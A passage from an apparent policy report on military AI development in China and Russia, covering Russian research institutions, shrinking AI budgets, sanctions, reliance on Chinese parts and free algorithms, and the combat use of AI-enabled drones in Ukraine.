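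Despite their doubts, most of the experts favoured developing the technology. China also seems to put speed ahead of caution in procurement. A three-month trial may still be reasonable, because the buyer learns something even when a cheap prototype fails. It would be dangerous for the PLA to put prototypes into service after only a short demonstration, but the tenders do not show whether it does.

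### Russia under war and sanctions

Russia has many organisations for military AI. The Advanced Research Foundation, founded in 2012, develops unmanned vehicles among other projects. The defence ministry opened a research campus called ERA in 2018, added an AI laboratory there in 2019, and created an AI department in 2021. Officials are meant to assess promising civilian technology and pass successful projects to ERA for testing. Official sources claimed that the ministry's innovation directorate had supported more than 500 projects by September 2022 and planned to complete 222 of them that year. They did not make clear how many of the projects involved machine learning, or what the tests measured.

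Russia does not publish its military spending on AI, but civilian figures suggest that money is short. In 2019 planners estimated that AI development would need 56.8 billion roubles over four years, or 14.2 billion a year. The revised plan of December 2022 allowed 24.6 billion over the seven years to 2030, about 3.5 billion a year. This cut of roughly three-quarters affects the armed forces because they draw on civilian laboratories and companies.

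Sanctions and the war have made the shortage worse. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, stopped selling to Russia, and many specialists left after the government began calling up reservists in September 2022. The digital ministry said sanctions did little harm because most algorithms are free to download. Russia has also turned to China for components and joint research. Relying on free algorithms and on China leaves Russian developers more dependent on models and parts made by others, and so more exposed to hidden backdoors. Because the Russian army has few suppliers, it is also in a weak position to ask them where their data came from.

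Russian officials have said that adversaries could exploit the weaknesses AI creates, but they also hope AI will help Russia catch up with the West. The known rules do little to resolve this tension. Russia's national code of AI ethics, from 2021, is voluntary and covers only civilian systems. No Russian programme comparable to SABER appears to be public, although a classified one could exist.

In Russia, combat has partly replaced formal trials. ZALA, a Russian drone maker, claims that its KUB attack drone can use AI to select and strike targets, and commanders in Ukraine will soon learn whether it hits them. That gives Russia evidence that China lacks. But when a drone misses, it is seldom clear whether deceptive paint, jamming or an ordinary fault was the cause, and a factory under pressure to replace losses has little time to find out. Vladimir Putin concluded from the war that the most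 effective weapons act fast and almost automatically. Russia, too, very probably puts speed ahead of testing, though the evidence is thinner than for the United States and China.
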